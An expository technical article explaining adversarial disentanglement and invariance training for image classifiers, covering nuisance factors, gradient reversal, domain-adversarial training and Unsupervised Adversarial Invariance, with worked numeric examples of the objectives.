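# Adversarial disentanglement for image classifiers that meet unseen nuisance factors

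## Nuisance factors and why unseen ones cause errors

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". Engineers train it on correctly labeled pictures. Its accuracy often drops when later pictures differ from the training pictures in ways unrelated to the label. Adversarial disentanglement is a family of training methods, most of them from 2016 to 2022, that try to prevent this drop by separating what the network extracts from a picture into two parts, one with the information that the label depends on and one with the rest.

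Rotated digits are a simple example. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018) rotated each image in MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, by 0, ±22.5 or ±45 degrees. An ordinary classifier trained on these images got 97% of test digits right at the same angles. Its accuracy fell to 83% at 55 degrees, ten degrees past the largest training angle, and to 67% at 65 degrees. The drop is much steeper when a classifier trains only on upright digits. In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026), one such classifier, of a common design and trained on synthetic digits, fell to 66% accuracy at 15 degrees and 12% at 45 degrees, where guessing would give 10%.

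A nuisance factor is a property of the image that varies but does not determine the label, such as rotation in these experiments or lighting in face recognition. Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the task, and sometimes on how much the property varies. For example, rotation is a nuisance for digits only within limits, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9.

The first part of the network, the encoder, turns the image *x* into a vector of numbers called the code, and a smaller predictor computes the label *y* from that code. Ordinary training adjusts both parts to predict the training labels correctly, but it doesn't penalise a code that also records the angle. A 7 leaning left and a 7 leaning right can therefore end up in separate regions of the code, and the predictor can learn both regions without making any training errors. When Jaiswal and colleagues plotted the ordinary classifier's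 codes for digits rotated 55 degrees to either side, some digits had split into separate clusters by angle.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the factors behind simple images, such as an object's size or orientation. When a factor lay outside the training range, the networks tended to predict a value inside it. A digit classifier may likewise treat a 65-degree tilt as a 45-degree one and so confuse the strokes, but this is an inference, since the experiment measured predictions of the factors and not digit labels.

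Mutual information puts a number on how much the code reveals about the angle. It measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a nuisance *s* and a code *e*,

*I(s; e) = H(s) − H(s | e)*,

where *H(s)* is the uncertainty about the nuisance, in bits, and *H(s | e)* is the uncertainty that remains once the code is known. Five equally likely angles carry log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A code that gives the angle away completely has a mutual information of 2.3 bits with it, and a code that is independent of the angle has zero. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, build their definitions on this quantity. In their terms a nuisance affects the image but satisfies *I(y; s) = 0*, and a code is invariant to the nuisance if *I(e; s) = 0*. Common usage is looser than the first of these conditions. It also counts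 as a nuisance a background colour that happens to accompany the label in one particular training set.

Mutual information is hard to compute for the large codes of a neural network, so many methods instead use an adversary, a second network that predicts the unwanted information, here the angle, from the code. The adversary is trained to improve its predictions, while the encoder is trained to make them fail. If the code carries nothing about five equally frequent angles, no adversary can be right more than one time in five on average. "Adversarial" here refers to this second network, not to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image's pixels to fool a trained classifier.

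### Three ways in which a nuisance can be unseen

The tilted digits are a case of new values, because rotation varied during training but the test images have an angle that the training images lacked. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines this case formally. A value has probability zero in training and a positive probability in testing, and the training set contains at least two other values of the same nuisance. The last condition matters because a network trained on only one value has no examples from which to learn that the value is irrelevant.

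It also matters whether the new value lies between the training values or outside their range. In a second experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues tested interpolation by training on computer renderings of chairs from every other viewing angle and testing on the angles in between. Classifying a digit at 55 degrees after training that stopped at 45 requires extrapolation, which is usually harder, even for recent systems. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied image generators, not classifiers, and asked them to draw circles of sizes absent from training. The generators were right 97% of the time for sizes between the training sizes and about half the time for sizes beyond the range, and they stopped being reliable about four pixels above the largest training radius. Results for rotation varied widely among ten training runs that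 differed only in their random starting point. Four runs handled every angle outside the training range, and three failed near the angle farthest from it. It is therefore worth training a classifier several times before trusting its results on new angles.

Pose causes errors on everyday objects too. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed rotated 3D models of 51 kinds of object to people and to networks, which had to choose between two names. People with unlimited time were right 99% of the time. The best of five large vision networks managed 70%, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because the researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network misclassified them, but the best network still reached only 82% on the remaining rotated images.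 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles text as well as images, scored 98%. All the AI models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and a very large training set may include unusual poses.

A different problem arises when the test images combine labels and nuisance values in new ways, even if each label and value occurred in training. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a training set with only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Colour predicts shape perfectly there, so a network that relies on colour makes no training errors but then labels a red heart "square". A correlation shift is a change between training and test in how strongly the nuisance and the label are associated. The usual test case is Colored MNIST, in which the digits are red or green and the link between colour and label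 reverses in the test images. *Improved Multi-Source Domain Adaptation by Preservation of Factors* (2020) offers the plausible explanation that a network is likely to learn two values as a single feature when they appear only together.

More images of the same few pairings do not help much with this. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in controlled experiments that success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the training data rather than the quantity. Two widely used pretrained networks, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. Sethi and colleagues found the same pattern in their generators, which did better with many combinations and few images of each than with few combinations and many images of each.

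The remaining possibility is a new kind of nuisance, one that never varied in training. Jaiswal and colleagues trained classifiers on rotated digits and tested them on digits whose strokes they had artificially thinned or thickened. In the training set, stroke thickness was unlabelled and varied only through ordinary differences in handwriting. This more or less fails the condition that Wiles and colleagues set for new values, which is that training include at least two values. An adversary that predicts rotation doesn't help either, because it doesn't penalize information about thickness in the code.

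Photographs present the same problem with many more nuisance factors. For *CNS-Bench* (2025), Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues generated pictures of objects from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and added 14 changes of weather or artistic style, each at five strengths. They tested more than 40 classifiers on these pictures. The best classifier varied with the kind of change and its strength, so a ranking for light snow may not hold for heavy snow.

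A method can handle one of these three situations and fail in another. In the digit experiments, an adversarial method trained with rotation labels matched the plain baseline (the same classifier trained only to predict the class label) at 55 degrees, but did worse than it at every stroke thickness tested. In a larger study, *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) grouped datasets by whether new values or changed correlations dominated. Most of the algorithms they tested beat the plain baseline on at most one of the two groups.

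Jeon and colleagues were more hopeful. They compared 26 methods, training over 100,000 models, and found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. But most of the specialised methods improved results little on any shift, and general measures such as simple alterations of the training images gave the strongest results overall. These findings only weakly support expecting a penalty aimed at rotation to help with thickness or colour. A team evaluating a classifier does better to work out which of the three situations the classifier will face in use and build a test for that one.

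### Inclusion and exclusion

The most common remedy for nuisances is data augmentation, in which the engineer rotates, shifts or recolours copies of the training images and trains the network on all of them with the original labels. Jaiswal and colleagues call this robustness by inclusion, because the network learns to connect each variant in its training data with the right label. However, training on 7s rotated by 22.5 and 45 degrees does not ensure that the network will recognise a 7 rotated by 65 degrees.

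Robustness by exclusion aims to keep the angle out of the code. A predictor that never receives the angle cannot learn to rely on it, so a new angle should not change its predictions. The digit experiments compare this method fairly directly with a plain baseline, because both were trained on the same rotated images. At 55 degrees, exclusion was 86% accurate and the baseline 83%. The gain is modest, and the argument for exclusion has a gap. Training enforces exclusion only on the training images, so an encoder that drops the angle at 45 degrees may let it through at 65.

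Adversarial training and augmentation combine well in practice. An adversary can remove rotation from the code only if the training images contain some rotation, which augmentation can easily supply.

Engineers can also build some insensitivity into the network's structure. Convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, makes a network largely insensitive to small shifts of the object when combined with a step that pools neighbouring values. But each nuisance needs separate design work, and some are hard to handle this way. Schott and colleagues point out that insensitivity to the rotation of a solid object is hard to build into a network that receives only flat pictures.

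### One code or two

Exclusion comes in two forms, which differ in what happens to the nuisance information once it is out of the way of the predictor:

```
Invariance learning
  image x → encoder → one code, nuisance removed → label y

Disentanglement
  image x → encoder → task code e1 → label y
                    → nuisance code e2 (the rest of the image)
```

Invariance learning trains a single code to discard information about the nuisance, while disentanglement moves that information into a second code. The task code *e1* should hold the information needed to predict the label, the nuisance code *e2* should hold everything else about the image, and the two should share no information (*I(e1; e2) = 0*). For a tilted 7, *e1* would record that it is a 7, and *e2* would record the tilt, the thickness of the strokes and the writer's habits. The term is not always used this way. Achille and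 Soatto, for instance, call a single code disentangled when its components are independent of one another.

The second code may help with nuisances that nobody has labelled, although the classifier never uses it to predict the label. Training an adversary to predict the angle requires the correct angle of every training image, and for most photographs no one has recorded the lighting, pose or weather. In the two-code design, the image can take the place of those labels. A decoder network must redraw the image from the codes, so at least one of them must contain information about tilt and thickness. Training makes the task code unreliable for redrawing, which favours storing that information in *e2*. The adversaries predict one code from the other instead of predicting a named nuisance.

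In principle a single code could achieve the same without labels. Achille and Soatto prove that if a code *e* keeps all the information in the image about the label, then for every nuisance

*I(e; s) ≤ I(e; x) − I(x; y)*.

The right-hand side is the amount of information in the code beyond what the label requires. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. If a code identifies the digit and holds exactly that much information about the image, it cannot also hold information about the angle, the thickness or any other factor, including those nobody thought to list. However, in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (2019), Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues argue that such compression is hard to optimise in practice, because the encoder must separate the useful information from the rest before it can discard only the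 rest. A second code is meant to make that separation easier to learn.

Neither route works without nuisance labels when the nuisance is correlated with the class label in the training data. If every 3 in the training set is red, redness helps to predict "3", so by the only standard available during training it belongs in the task code. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this limit of their own method in *Unified Adversarial Invariance*. Without nuisance labels, the method can discard only what is uncorrelated with the class label, so they add an adversary that uses nuisance labels to remove correlated nuisances.

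## Removing a labelled nuisance with an adversary

The simplest procedure applies when every training image has a nuisance label *s* as well as a class label *y*. For example, a program that rotates digits by five chosen angles can record each image's angle as *s*. The procedure trains an encoder, a predictor and an adversary together, and the predictor and adversary both take the encoder's output, a single code *e*, as input. After training, the engineer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and predictor as an ordinary classifier, which runs no slower than one trained without an adversary.

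### The objective and one training step

The predictor and the adversary each have a loss, a number that is low when the network gives a high probability to the right answer. The label loss, L_label, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class. The adversary's loss, L_adv, is the same average for the correct angle. Training has two objectives:

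```
encoder and predictor:   minimise   L_label − λ · L_adv
adversary:               minimise   L_adv
```

Because of the minus sign, raising the adversary's loss lowers the encoder's objective. The predictor's parameters affect only L_label, so the predictor just learns to classify. The weight λ sets how strongly training favours removing the angle over reducing the label loss, and λ = 0 gives the plain baseline. Papers usually present both lines as one minimax problem, in which the encoder and predictor minimise L_label − λ · L_adv and the adversary maximises it. The two forms are equivalent because L_adv has a minus sign in this expression, so the adversary maximises the expression by minimising L_adv.

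One training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes codes for a small batch of images, and the predictor and the adversary compute their answers from those codes.
2. The software computes both losses and their gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a loss rises as each parameter rises.
3. The predictor's parameters move against the gradient of L_label and the adversary's move against the gradient of L_adv, so each network improves at its own task.
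4. The encoder's parameters move against the gradient of L_label but along the gradient of L_adv, scaled by λ.

For an encoder parameter θ and a learning rate μ, the last step is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ).

Suppose that raising θ increases the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket equals −0.3, so θ goes up, and the code becomes slightly worse for classification and considerably worse for predicting the angle. With λ = 0.1, the bracket equals 0.15, so θ goes down, as it would in the plain baseline.

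Standard training software updates every parameter to lower one total loss, but here the adversary must lower L_adv while the encoder raises it. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the code on unchanged in the forward pass, and in the backward pass it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. The software can then minimise L_label + L_adv, because the layer reverses the gradient of L_adv only for the encoder.

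The sign of the adversary's term in the combined loss is easy to get wrong. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), a longer account of the method, puts a minus before this term even though the formula already includes the reversal layer. The 2014 paper correctly uses a plus. Code that followed the 2015 formula literally would train the adversary to do worse at its task and the encoder to help the adversary.

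Early in training the adversary has learned little, so its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised λ gradually from 0 towards 1 according to

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10*p*)) − 1,

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They applied the schedule only to the encoder, and the adversary learned at its full rate throughout.

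### Domain-adversarial training and controllable invariance

Ganin and colleagues developed the method for domain adaptation, in which an engineer has labelled images from one source and wants to classify images from another. In one experiment, the source images were MNIST digits and the target images were digits blended into patches of colour photographs. The adversary predicted which set an image came from. Its loss covered both sets, but the label loss covered only the source images because the target images had no class labels in training.

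The original method therefore needs images of the new condition during training, so it can't help with a condition that first appears afterwards. Cheung, Savine and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images*, used it to classify organs in CT scans with simulated ring artefacts, circular streaks caused by small detector errors. Their classifier needed no organ labels for the scans with artefacts, and did far better on them than one trained only on clean scans. But it did train on scans with ring artefacts, so they were not an unseen nuisance.

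Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, considered a nuisance with many values and a training set in which every image has a class label and a nuisance label. Some earlier methods penalised the difference between the codes for each pair of nuisance values, which takes 10 comparisons for 5 values and 190 for 20. An adversary needs only one extra output for each extra value. In their face-recognition experiment, the nuisance was lighting from five directions, and the encoder received the lighting label along with the image. The argument for this is that an encoder given a label marking a picture as dark can learn to brighten it.

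The extra input is a drawback for unseen nuisances, because the classifier needs the lighting label of every new image and has no trained input for a sixth lighting direction. A team preparing for new lighting should probably leave the input out.

Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* that without that input the two methods become the same model for supervised classification. If every image has a class label, the label loss covers the whole training set and the distinction between source and target disappears. The domain is then a nuisance with two values, and an adversary with more outputs can handle five values. Both methods have an encoder, a predictor and an adversary with the objective given above. Xie and colleagues also trained theirs with gradient reversal.

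### What the game achieves at its optimum

Xie and colleagues worked out the ideal result, assuming networks flexible enough to represent any function and training that finds the best solution. For a fixed encoder, the best possible adversary outputs the true proportions of the nuisance values among images with a given code, *p(s | e)*. Its average loss then equals *H(s | e)*, and the best predictor's loss is likewise *H(y | e)*. The encoder's objective becomes

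*H(y | e) − λ H(s | e)*.

The training set fixes *H(s)*, so by the definition of mutual information the encoder minimises, up to a constant,

*H(y | e) + λ I(s; e)*.

The adversary indirectly penalises mutual information between the codes and the nuisance. When the penalty reaches zero, the codes have the same distribution for every nuisance value in the training set.

This is a statement about whole collections of images, so a particular 7 may still get a different code when someone rotates it, provided that the codes of all the tilted digits are distributed like those of all the upright ones. The label loss keeps the codes of tilted 7s among those of upright 7s. In domain adaptation, where the target images have no class labels, the adversary's objective would be met equally well if the codes of target 7s fell among those of source 1s.

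When the nuisance is unrelated to the class, both terms can reach their best values together, and in theory the size of λ makes no difference, but if the two are correlated, the terms trade off against each other. In practice, training falls short of the ideal even without correlation. In Xie and colleagues' face experiment, a classifier could still identify the lighting direction from the code 57% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

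### A worked example with two values

In a training set with equal numbers of upright and tilted digits, one on-off feature of the code might initially be on for 90% of the upright digits and 10% of the tilted ones. The best adversary using only this feature predicts "upright" when it is on and "tilted" when it is off, and is right 90% of the time. During training, the encoder brings the two percentages closer together.

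| Stage | Feature on, upright digits | Feature on, tilted digits | Adversary's best accuracy | Adversary's loss (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Midway | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| End | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At the end the feature is on for half the digits of each kind, so it is useless for telling them apart. Mutual information falls faster than accuracy. When the adversary's accuracy has fallen halfway to chance, to 70%, more than three quarters of the information has already gone. Ganin and colleagues measured the separation between two domains as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier that tells the domains apart. This measure is 1.6 at the start of this example, 0.8 midway and 0 at the end.

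Whether the encoder makes this change depends on λ and on how much the change raises the label loss. Suppose that hiding the tilt raises the label loss from 0.20 to 0.25 bits. With λ = 1, the encoder's objective drops from 0.20 − 0.47 = −0.27 to 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.75, so it is better to hide the tilt. With λ = 0.05, the objective rises from about 0.18 to 0.20, so it is better to keep the tilt in the code. The two options are equal when λ is about 0.09.

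The encoder could briefly push the adversary's accuracy below 50%. But an adversary that is right only 10% of the time would be right 90% of the time if its answers were reversed, and a few updates will reverse them. Training can therefore settle only where the code carries no information about the nuisance.

The adversary's accuracy is a less reliable measure of leakage when some nuisance values are more common than others. If 80% of the digits are upright, an adversary that always predicts "upright" is right 80% of the time. Suppose the codes of half the images imply a 60% probability of "upright", and the codes of the other half imply 100%. The best possible accuracy is still 80%, yet the code holds about 0.24 bits about the tilt. The adversary's loss reflects this leak, which is one reason to train on the loss and to balance the nuisance values where possible.

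### Categorical and continuous nuisances

For a nuisance with a few distinct values, the adversary is an ordinary classifier with one output per value. But some nuisances, such as rotation in real photographs, vary continuously. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, handled continuous nuisances with an adversary that outputs a probability density over the nuisance's values. In one experiment the density was a mixture of five bell curves, and the adversary output 15 numbers for their centres, widths and weights. The adversary's loss is −log of the density at the true value, and the argument about the optimum still applies.

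A simpler adversary predicts the angle as one number and is scored by its squared error. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) uses squared error in a related method because each value of a continuous nuisance has very few training images. But squared error can miss information when it is the only penalty on the code. For example, digits might be tilted left and right equally often, and the code might record the size of the tilt but not its direction. The average angle is then zero for every code, so the best squared-error prediction is always zero and the adversary appears to have failed. For a digit tilted by 45 degrees, an adversary that outputs a density would predict two peaks, one at 45 degrees to each side, and the encoder would receive a gradient to remove them.

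Louppe and colleagues attached their adversary to the predictor's output instead of to the code. This requires less, since the code may still contain the nuisance as long as the scores don't depend on it. That is enough if a team will use only those scores, but training other predictors on the same code requires an adversary on the code itself.

They also showed how to choose λ when accuracy and invariance conflict. Their task, from particle physics, used measurements of particle sprays, not images. The classifier had to identify the sprays produced by a certain particle, and the nuisance was the presence of other collisions at the same moment. The researchers scored each classifier by the statistical significance of the discovery it would support, which takes uncertainty about the nuisance into account. The best score was 7 with no penalty and about 7.8 with λ = 10. With λ = 500 the score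 fell again because the classifier lost too much accuracy. The label loss alone would have favoured λ = 0, so it makes sense to choose λ by how well the classifier performs its intended task. For an image classifier, the measure could be accuracy on a nuisance value held out of training.

### Several nuisances at once

To remove both rotation and stroke thickness, an engineer can give one adversary a set of outputs for each. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) does this to edit attributes of face photographs, such as glasses or apparent age. *Nuisance-Label Supervision* (Wei, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a separate adversary for each nuisance and adds the losses together. Separate adversaries are convenient when labels are incomplete, because an image labelled only for blur can go through the blur adversary alone.

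Adding the losses penalises information about each nuisance individually, but in theory a code can be independent of each of two nuisances and still depend on their combination. For example, a feature could be on when a digit is either tilted and thick or upright and thin. If all four combinations are equally common, this feature doesn't help predict the tilt or the thickness alone, but it narrows the four combinations to two. A single adversary that predicts the combination would detect this. However, with five angles, three thicknesses and four backgrounds, it would need 60 outputs, and each combination would have fewer training images.

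### Nuisance labels at no extra cost

Labelling nuisances by hand is expensive, but Wei and colleagues identified three sources of labels that engineers usually throw away. The first is data augmentation, since a program that blurs an image or adds noise can save how much it applied. The second is the record of how a dataset was made, such as which camera filmed a scene. The third is computer graphics, where the settings used to produce an image include its exact viewpoint, background and textures.

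Augmentation alone already helps, so it has to be the baseline for measuring the adversary's contribution. On corrupted MNIST digits, Wei and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%, and adding an adversary to predict the noise strength raised it by another 0.1 points. The adversary added more, 1.7 points, when they trained a human-action classifier on rendered videos and tested it on new viewpoints, actors and backgrounds.

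Researchers still use the approach. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies gradient reversal to a gender label and gives the adversary a learning rate five times the encoder's. In *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026), Moore, Leijser and colleagues used what may be the easiest label to obtain, which is whether a program had altered the image. They wanted to reconstruct brain scans of newborns from incomplete measurements but had only adult scans for training. Their program altered copies of the adult scans to resemble newborn brains, mainly by swapping the brightness of white and grey matter, and the adversary predicted which scans had been altered.

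On real newborn scans, which were not in the training data, adding the adversary improved on augmentation alone by three of four measurements. For instance, structural similarity to the true image rose from 0.895 to 0.924 when the network had about a quarter of the usual data. But the adversary lowered quality on adult scans. The task was also reconstruction, not classification, and the researchers knew in advance how newborn brains differ from adult ones. Engineers can design this kind of augmentation only for new conditions they can at least roughly predict.

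### Giving the decoder the nuisance label

Some teams want a code that keeps most of the image's content so that it can serve several tasks, so they train a decoder to reconstruct the image from the code. The decoder needs the angle to redraw a tilted 7, so the reconstruction loss encourages the code to keep the angle while the adversary's loss encourages the code to remove it. Giving the recorded angle directly to the decoder resolves this conflict, because the code no longer needs to contain the angle.

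Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, tested whether giving an autoencoder the nuisance label is enough to keep that label out of its code. They used MNIST, with digit class as the nuisance and handwriting style as the content to keep, the reverse of the usual roles. When neither the encoder nor the decoder received the class, a separate network could recover it from the code 97.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 84.1% when the decoder received the class and to 75.1% when both did, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The decoder no longer had to get the class from the code, but training did not require the encoder to remove it.

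Adding an adversary brought recovery close to chance and only slightly worsened the model's fit to the images. When Wang and colleagues used an adversary without giving the class to the decoder, the generated images became much worse, so the adversary works best when the decoder also receives the class. If only the decoder receives the nuisance label, a team can discard the decoder after training and classify new images without nuisance labels.

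Here the recorded label serves as the nuisance code *e2*. It gives the decoder information that the decoder needs but the predictor should not have. Unlike *e2*, the label has content that a person chose in advance.

### Nuisances without a label

That choice limits every version of the procedure. If the adversary predicts the angle, the predictor can still use stroke thickness without penalty, unless thickness is related to the angle.

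An adversary trained to remove one nuisance can also make a classifier more robust to another. In Wei and colleagues' video experiments, an adversary that predicted the actor's appearance raised accuracy on new camera viewpoints from 73.6% to 74.8%. An adversary for one kind of image noise helped slightly with other kinds. These gains are small, and the objective doesn't guarantee them for other pairs of nuisances.

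Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) argue in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that the adversary is unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive. They replace it with a penalty in a single information-theoretic objective, which they optimise directly, but their method also removes only the factors that the engineer specifies. To remove stroke thickness with any of these methods, someone must first think of it and then record it for the training images.

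## Separating nuisances that have no labels

Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance (Jaiswal et al., 2018) can remove nuisances that nobody has listed or recorded. It uses the two-code design outlined earlier and trains only on images and their class labels, so "unsupervised" refers only to the nuisances.

### The networks and the objective

The encoder turns each image into a task code *e1* and a nuisance code *e2*. Four other networks use these codes during training:

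```
predictor:     e1                  → label y
decoder:       noisy e1 and e2     → redrawn image
adversary A:   e1                  → estimate of e2
adversary B:   e2                  → estimate of e1
```

The noise comes from dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of *e1* to zero and chooses new ones at every training step. The decoder receives this noisy copy of *e1*, while the predictor and adversary A receive the original.

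Each network has a loss. L_label is the predictor's loss from the previous section, L_image is the squared difference between the original and the redrawn image, and L_A and L_B are the adversaries' mean squared errors. With weights α, β and γ, the two sides of the game are:

```
encoder, predictor, decoder:   minimise   α · L_label + β · L_image − γ · (L_A + L_B)
adversaries:                   minimise   L_A + L_B
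```

As in the single-code method, the engineer keeps only the encoder and the predictor after training.

### The sign of the adversarial term

The formula published by Jaiswal and colleagues adds all three terms, with no minus sign before the adversarial losses. The encoder's side minimises this sum and the adversaries maximise it. If the adversarial losses were ordinary squared errors, maximising the sum would train the adversaries to predict badly. The formula works only if these losses are already negative errors, which the notation does not show.

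This can mislead anyone who reimplements the method. Peri, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Robust speaker recognition using unsupervised adversarial invariance*, applied it to voice recordings. They printed the same plus sign and explicitly defined the adversarial losses as mean squared errors. Code that followed their formula literally would train the encoder to make the two codes easy to predict from each other. In *Discovery and Separation of Features*, Jaiswal and colleagues later restated the original objective in terms of mutual information, with the sign in plain view. Training should maximise

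α *I(e1; y)* + *I(x; ẽ1, e2)* − γ *I(e1; e2)*,

where *ẽ1* is the noisy copy of the task code.

In the implementation that Jaiswal and colleagues describe in *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, the adversaries' targets are the true codes while the adversaries train, and random numbers between −1 and 1 while the encoder trains. The encoder learns to reduce the error against these random targets, so its loss needs no minus sign. The average squared error of an estimate *g* against such a random number is *g*² + 1/3, which is lowest at *g* = 0. The encoder therefore learns to produce codes from which the adversaries can output only zeros, whatever the image. Their *Adversarial Forgetting* also uses random targets in place of gradient reversal.

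Random targets also keep the encoder from lowering its loss just by scaling up its codes. If the loss simply subtracted the adversaries' squared errors, the encoder could multiply its codes by ten and raise those errors a hundredfold without hiding any information. The 2019 implementation also limits every entry of both codes to the range from −1 to 1.

### What the noise and the adversaries prevent

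Without the noise, the decoder could rebuild the image from the task code *e1* alone. That code could then hold the whole image, including the angle of a tilted digit, while *e2* held no information about the image. All the losses would look good, because the predictor and decoder would work well and the adversaries would fail on two codes with nothing in common. But the classifier would be no more robust than the plain baseline.

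Without the adversaries, both codes could hold the same information. The noise gives the encoder a reason to put the angle in *e2*, but no strong reason to take it out of *e1*. An identity that Jaiswal and colleagues derive in *Discovery and Separation of Features* measures the overlap:

*I(e1; e2) = I(e1; x) + I(e2; x) − I(x; e1, e2)*.

Suppose *e1* records the digit and its angle, which takes about 5.6 bits for ten digits and five angles, and *e2* records the angle again, which takes 2.3 bits. Together they hold only 5.6 bits about the image, so they share 2.3 bits. The adversaries are meant to remove this overlap.

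When the nuisance is rotation, an encoder with random starting parameters passes some information about the angle to both codes. For a tilted 7, the decoder can get the angle reliably only from *e2*, because dropout often deletes the relevant entries of *e1*. When those entries are missing and *e2* doesn't supply the angle, the best the decoder can produce is a blurred average of 7s at several angles. Lowering the image loss therefore increases the information about the angle in *e2*.

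When both codes contain the angle, each adversary can partly predict one code from the other. The encoder can stop this by deleting the angle from either code. Deleting it from *e2* would make the redrawn images worse, while deleting it from *e1* doesn't hurt the predictor and barely hurts the decoder, so the encoder deletes it from *e1*. The same process removes the digit's identity from *e2*, even though it would help the decoder there, because deleting it from *e1* would ruin the predictor's accuracy.

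In the experiment with rotated digits, the separation was substantial but incomplete. A classifier trained afterwards to predict the angle was correct 77% of the time from *e2* and 34% of the time from *e1*, compared with 20% for guessing.

Dropout may be one reason for the remaining leakage, because an encoder can protect information from it by storing the same information in several entries. Peri and colleagues set 75% of the entries to zero on average, so a single entry survives one time in four. But if ten entries all record the angle, at least one survives 94% of the time. The decoder could then read the angle from the noisy copy, and the encoder would have little pressure to move it to *e2*. In the published reviews of the original paper, which NeurIPS accepted in 2018, one reviewer asked for a better justification of dropout and another asked for tests with different amounts of noise.

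### What the loss weights mean

Jaiswal and colleagues used weights of α = 100 for prediction, β = 0.1 for reconstruction and γ = 1 for disentanglement on all their datasets. An invented example shows how these weights affect the training objective for one image of a tilted 7. The predictor gives the correct label a probability of 95%, so its loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.0513. The average squared error per pixel is 0.02 when *e2* encodes the tilt and 0.04 when it doesn't. The adversaries' errors total 0.45 when both codes contain the tilt and 0.61 when only one does.

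| Where the tilt is stored | 100 × label loss | 0.1 × image loss | 1 × adversaries' errors (subtracted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both codes | 5.13 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 4.682 |
| *e1* only | 5.13 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 4.524 |
| *e2* only | 5.13 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 4.522 |

The adversarial terms strongly penalise storing the tilt in both codes, but they don't depend on which single code stores it, because two codes can be independent even when the nuisance is entirely in the task code. In this example, only the image loss is lower when the tilt is in *e2*, and the difference is 0.002. The label loss would change by the same amount if the predicted probability rose from 95% to 95.002%. If keeping the tilt in *e1* improved predictions on the training images by more than that, the total loss would be lower with the tilt left there.

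The size of this preference depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared errors of the pixels. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, summing them instead of averaging increases the advantage of *e2* from 0.002 to about 1.6. A team that copies the published weights should therefore check how its software computes each loss. The weights may also need to change for other data. Peri and colleagues, whose inputs were numerical summaries of recordings, settled on 100, 5 and 50.

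The ratio α/β sets the balance between prediction and reconstruction, and Jaiswal and colleagues analyse both extremes. When the ratio is very large, the image loss has little effect and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. The task code must hold what the label requires, but may also hold any amount of other information. When the ratio is close to zero, the model becomes an autoencoder, a network that only learns to reconstruct its input. All the information moves to *e2*, the more reliable input to the decoder, and the predictor receives an empty code.

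Between these extremes, raising β moves nuisance information out of *e1* first, because it doesn't help prediction. Information about the label follows only when the gain in reconstruction outweighs the loss in prediction. Jaiswal and colleagues tested this in *Unified Adversarial Invariance* on faces and rotated digits, raising β from 0.000001 to 1 with the other two weights fixed. Classification accuracy rose and then fell, consistent with this analysis.

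### Whether the objectives conflict

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that prediction and disentanglement can both reach their best values at once, which they call a win-win equilibrium. This happens when *e1* holds exactly the factors that determine the label and *e2* holds all the others, because the predictor then has everything it needs and neither code helps to predict the other.

This argument leaves out reconstruction, which can work against the separation. Under the ideal separation, the decoder can get the digit's identity only from the noisy copy of *e1*. When dropout deletes that information, the decoder would reconstruct the image better if *e2* also held it. The ideal separation therefore generally doesn't minimize reconstruction error, which explains why too large a β harms classification.

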